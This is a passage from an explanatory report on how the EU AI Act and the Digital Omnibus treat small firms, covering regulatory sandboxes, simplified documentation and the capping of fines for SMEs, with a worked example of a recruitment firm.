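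Sandboxes also need officials who understand both the technology and the law and have time to work with individual companies. Countries that were late to appoint a supervisor may struggle to provide these officials. The Act requires member states to allocate sufficient resources, but a small authority will still have to choose between advising a few firms closely and supervising the rest of the market.

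The Commission's rules must give participation in any national sandbox the same legal effect across the EU, which should reduce coordination problems. But an authority in one country may hesitate to rely on another's report if it thinks the tests were weak. Common procedures and published reports would help, but publishing a report requires the company's consent.

It is less certain that companies will want to take part in a sandbox. They get free expert advice and some protection, but they have to show an unfinished product to the body that may later investigate them. For a firm with an ordinary product and a good lawyer, taking part may not be worth several months. A sandbox is more attractive when the legal question is new, or when customers want reassurance that the firm cannot provide alone.

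Evidence from pilots is still limited. Spain created a pilot sandbox by decree in November 2023 and later chose twelve high-risk systems for it, which shows that authorities can run a sandbox and that companies will apply. But a pilot can't yet show how much an exit report helps in an assessment under the high-risk rules, because those rules do not apply yet.

The Omnibus also lets the AI Office open an EU-level sandbox, with priority for SMEs and somewhat larger firms. The sandbox is only for systems that the Office itself supervises, so most companies that build on another firm's language model will not be eligible.

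### Other help for small firms

SMEs can use a simplified form for their technical documentation. All SMEs, including the recruitment firm, can also take a simplified approach to parts of the quality management system. Before the Omnibus, only microenterprises, with fewer than ten staff, could do this. Assessment bodies must also reduce their fees for smaller companies, but this doesn't help a firm that checks its own product.

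The Omnibus extended some of the help to small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown the SME limits but have fewer than 750 staff. The European Commission estimated that its proposal would make compliance easier for another 8,250 companies, partly by simplifying documentation. *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, by the European transport-technology partnership ERTICO, also lists capped fines among the support for SMEs and mid-caps. Some help is still limited to SMEs, including the guarantee of free access to sandboxes.

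The cap on fines makes the largest financial difference. For most breaches by companies using or selling AI systems, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For SMEs, it is whichever is lower. If the recruitment firm has a turnover of €4 million, its maximum fine is 3% of that, or €120,000. Without the SME rule, it would be €15 million, almost four years' turnover.

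| Type of breach | Standard limits | Maximum for an SME with €4 million turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Using or selling a banned system | €35 million or 7% | €280,000 |
| Most other duties | €15 million or 3% | €120,000 |
| Giving authorities false or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% | €40,000 |

These are the maximum fines, and they don't include other costs, such as compensating applicants or withdrawing the software from sale.

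ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), from a trade group for app developers, welcomes the Omnibus for addressing several of its members' concerns about disproportionate duties, but finds that gaps remain. Lower fines do little to reduce the ordinary cost of compliance, which the recruitment firm must pay even if it never breaks the law.
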